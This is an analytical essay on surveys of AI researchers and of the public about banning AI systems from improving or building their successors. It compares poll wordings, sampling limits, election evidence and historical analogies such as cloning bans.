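Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The paper calls the participants leading researchers, although five of the nine academics were PhD students.

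Seven participants came from a search for papers on the subject and eight from conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. In all, the team invited 182 researchers.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other danger arrive faster. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, often because computing power or data might run short.

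The participants agreed much less about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. This covers more than bans, but the interviewers also had an optional question about a treaty against AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously. One participant argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". A third feared that AI would cross an early threshold without much happening, and that the law would meanwhile have blocked useful progress.

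A former employee of a frontier developer called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Schauer's argument for rules. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and often said so without being asked.

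Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, and all of them said they discussed it regularly at work. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Both groups may be biased. One PhD student said that academics who raise the idea risk being taken for crackpots, while companies attract believers and have investors to impress. The interviews took place a year before Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research work, so some academics may have changed their minds.

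The sample is too small and selective to show what AI researchers in general think. If Field and colleagues had chosen 25 people at random, the 20 would suggest a true share between about 61% and 91%. But 157 of the people they invited didn't take part, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Depending on what those 157 think, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable, because each company researcher makes up 14% of that group.

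The results are somewhat uncertain because one person developed the categories alone and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, but in the chart only half of the 20 people with a clear view did. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave, which show that someone can fear automated AI research and still doubt that a red line would help.

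### A British poll on self-improving AI

Most polls on AI cover superintelligence, the pace of development or regulation in general. A person might want to forbid superintelligence and still be happy for AI to improve weaker systems, so these polls don't show support for a ban on AI improving AI.

YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults online for the campaign group ControlAI on January 16 and 17, 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve". Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, says the question covered systems that can make themselves "smarter or more powerful".

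Both descriptions concern what a system can do to itself. Neither mentions successors or distinguishes an AI that works alone from one that helps an engineer. The 63% could therefore include both people who would support only Bengio's narrow ban and people who would support one as broad as ControlAI's.

The same poll found more support for some partial measures. 71% of respondents backed licensing and 87% backed a safety regime for AI development, which Perrigo describes as a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. But 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, so respondents weren't opposed to prohibition in itself. Part of the gap may arise because "escape" sounds dangerous and "improve" usually describes something good.

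Respondents judged each measure separately, so they didn't have to choose between a ban and a licence. At least 34% must have supported both (63 + 71 − 100), and a lawmaker can't learn from the poll which of the two those respondents would prefer.

### Polls on superintelligence and regulation

American polls in the autumn of 2026 found wide support for slowing or controlling AI. The highest figure for an outright prohibition comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm that asked likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, including 63% of Republicans. The question combined the two measures, so someone who wanted only the pause had to accept the ban as well. The communications firm Bryson Gillette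 found that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that most Americans opposed developing even human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position.

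Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have also found strong demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A developer could meet such standards while still letting its models build their successors.

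### When the question offers a middle way

In mid-September, Public First asked people in a poll for Politico whether to pause or continue developing more powerful AI. Among Americans, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac offered four answers instead of two. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that only 30% chose to pause until the systems' safety could be assessed, while 47% chose to slow down for the same purpose. Another 14% would keep the present pace and 5% would go faster.

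The polls differ in other ways, but the extra option probably explains much of the difference in results. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on as before would settle for slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, partly because of competition with China and the hope of medical advances.

Mentioning benefits may also reduce support for a pause. The Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), describes the alternative to a pause in Public First's poll as continuing work on more powerful models because of their great benefits for humanity. A pause led that option by 17 points in the United States, while the Sanders-Casar proposal led by 43 points in the Data for Progress poll. The mention of benefits can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because the two firms described different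 policies to different samples.

Regulation in general remains the more popular choice when survey questions mention its possible drawbacks. In August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. British adults asked to choose between safety and economic opportunity favoured regulation by ratios of between three to one and seven to one on the four clearest questions in Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*.

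People can want safety and still want to compete. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, and 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate. At least half of the sample must have held both views. But nearly half of 2024 Trump voters told Public First that the United States shouldn't give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. Many of them would probably not support a ban that applied only to Americans.

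| Pollster and sponsor | Dates | Sample | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | January 16–17, 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibiting AI that could improve itself recursively | 63% support |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Human-level AI | Most oppose it until proven safe and controllable |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 US adult citizens | Government regulation of AI | 65% say too little |
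| Data for Progress | Published September 9, 2026 | More than 1,300 US likely voters | Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pausing or continuing more powerful AI | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov for CBS News | September 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Pace of development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
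| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | Pace of development | 30% pause, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | Pace of development | 64% say too fast |
| Bryson Gillette | Published October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligence | Over half oppose |

### Is a ban easier to support than a partial limit?

Campaigners have good reason to think "no AI improving AI" makes a better slogan than a 90-day wait with exemptions, but people who remember the slogan may still choose a different policy.

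The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of public support for banning AI systems from improving AI systems. It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents chose between two policies at a time, and most policies were presented with the main objections to them. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it concerned powerful AI in general and not self-improvement.

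| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban beat no regulation by a wide margin but lost to mandatory standards three to one. If everyone answered every question, at least 42% of the sample preferred a ban to no regulation but didn't choose it over standards. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting the lack of regulation more than calling for prohibition. The poll had a margin of error of 4.2 points and used volunteers from online panels, but neither could plausibly account for a 45-point gap.

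Supporters of a ban can object that the question was unfair. The standards would require companies to adopt guardrails against AI that evades human control. Someone who believed the guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban, but the main argument for a ban is that nobody yet knows how to build guardrails that work. The question would be fairer if respondents were told that experts disagree about whether the standards would work.

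In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This comes close to a ban pending approval, but it drew more support than either the ban or the standards did when respondents chose between those two. Assuming again that everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of the sample agreed with the statement and also chose standards over a ban. Perhaps they saw a demonstration of control as a safety standard. People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so 82% is probably too high.

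The choice of verb can also affect how people answer. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. He asked a similar group whether the government should allow them, and 75% said no. Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically the same, but people were more reluctant to "forbid". A campaign for a ban might win more support by saying that companies should not be allowed to let AI build its successors.

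A direct test would randomly assign half the respondents to read a proposal that AI systems may not develop more capable AI systems, and the other half to read one that a new system must wait 90 days before it helps develop another. Both groups would see equally strong arguments for and against. With about 540 people in each group, the pollster would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63% and 71% in the British poll. The AI Policy Institute's survey had roughly the same total number of respondents, so the experiment would be cheap. Until someone runs it, the claim that the public would find a ban on self-improvement easier to support is a guess, and the existing evidence leans against it.

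### What people think they are banning

The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". Most people in its survey claimed at least a basic understanding, but 44% had used AI little or not at all. Very few respondents are likely to have had a settled view on whether an AI agent should tune a model's training settings overnight.

People often answer questions about things they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Some of the 63% who would prohibit recursive self-improvement probably knew nothing about it either, and perhaps answered that way because it sounded dangerous.

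Their answers still have value. Voters don't need to understand reactor design to want strict limits on nuclear power, and they can reasonably care more about who stays in control than about how training works. But their answers are better evidence of their views on control than of their views on any particular wording. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* warns that survey results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

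A pollster could measure understanding by describing a ban and then asking people what it forbids. If most people thought that ControlAI's condition still let engineers use AI to write training code, we could learn little from their support for it. Asking the same questions about a waiting period would show whether a ban is easier to understand. A ban's "none" is simpler than a waiting period's "90 days", but the word "improving" is harder to interpret than either.

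Respondents' distrust of the people in charge is easier to interpret. In the British poll, 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Beijing statement permits a ban that a company's own employee could waive, which would probably disappoint many of the people who say they want one. Americans also told AP-NORC that they had little confidence in either party to manage AI, which makes a federal agency a less obvious solution.

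### What elections can show

A candidate's vote total doesn't show how many voters support a ban on recursive self-improvement. When Abdul El-Sayed ran for the Senate in Michigan, such a ban was one of his many promises, and he was much better known for wanting government health insurance for everyone. People could vote for him because of his health policy while disliking the ban, or reject him while supporting it. Elections should still have some advantages over polls as evidence, because voting takes more effort than answering a poll and voters have to weigh AI against everything else they care about.

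The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, are also weak evidence of whether voters support a ban. AI can decide an election only if voters care about it and the candidates differ on it. On the main safety questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart. A voter who wanted strict limits but trusted neither party to impose them had little reason to switch sides. To learn more, researchers would have to compare candidates who backed a ban with otherwise similar candidates who didn't, or ask voters soon after the election what decided their vote.

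Local decisions on data centres seem to offer clearer evidence, because they concern a physical part of the AI industry. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025 after residents objected to its water and electricity use. That December, the council in Chandler, another Arizona city, unanimously rejected one too, and residents there had complained for years about noise from existing data centres. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices in November 2025, after a campaign largely about power bills.

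Nobody needed an opinion on AI building its successors to make these decisions. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of AI are distinct. In national polling, 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

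Some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre at all, 57% chose no data centre. That fell to 38% when the data centre's AI systems came with guardrails covering safety, security, transparency and workers' jobs. These guardrails would not have reduced noise or power bills, although people may also have trusted a regulated company to treat local residents better.

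### Wide support that may not last

Opponents of a ban can point out that majorities in polls often shrink once a campaign begins. For years, around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks on all gun buyers. In 2016, Maine's voters rejected such a measure and Nevada's passed one by less than a percentage point. Opponents of the measures had attacked the details, such as whether someone could lend a gun to a friend. A ban on AI self-improvement would start with less support and would face an industry with a lot of money to spend. Its opponents could ask whether it outlawed coding assistants, and under some proposed wordings it might.

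Supporters can reply that concern about AI is growing. The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers, and 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. Legislatures also pass many laws that few voters think about. A bill on an issue that voters rank low may pass if nobody fights it hard, but AI companies would fight a broad ban.

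The debate over human cloning shows that people can support a ban while disagreeing about what it should cover. In 2001 nearly nine in ten Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, and the House of Representatives voted to ban it. But some members of Congress wanted to forbid all cloning of human embryos, while others wanted to forbid only the birth of a cloned child and let medical research continue. The Senate never resolved this disagreement, and the United States still has no federal ban. Supporters of a ban on AI improving AI could easily split in a similar way, between those who would stop all AI help with AI research and those who would stop only fully autonomous AI research.

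Britain avoided the deadlock in 2001, when Parliament took only days to make it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb and left embryo research to a licensing authority. Lawmakers could treat AI the same way, with a ban much narrower than most of the slogans suggest. They could prohibit one definite act, such as letting a model launch a large training run without outside approval, and regulate the rest.
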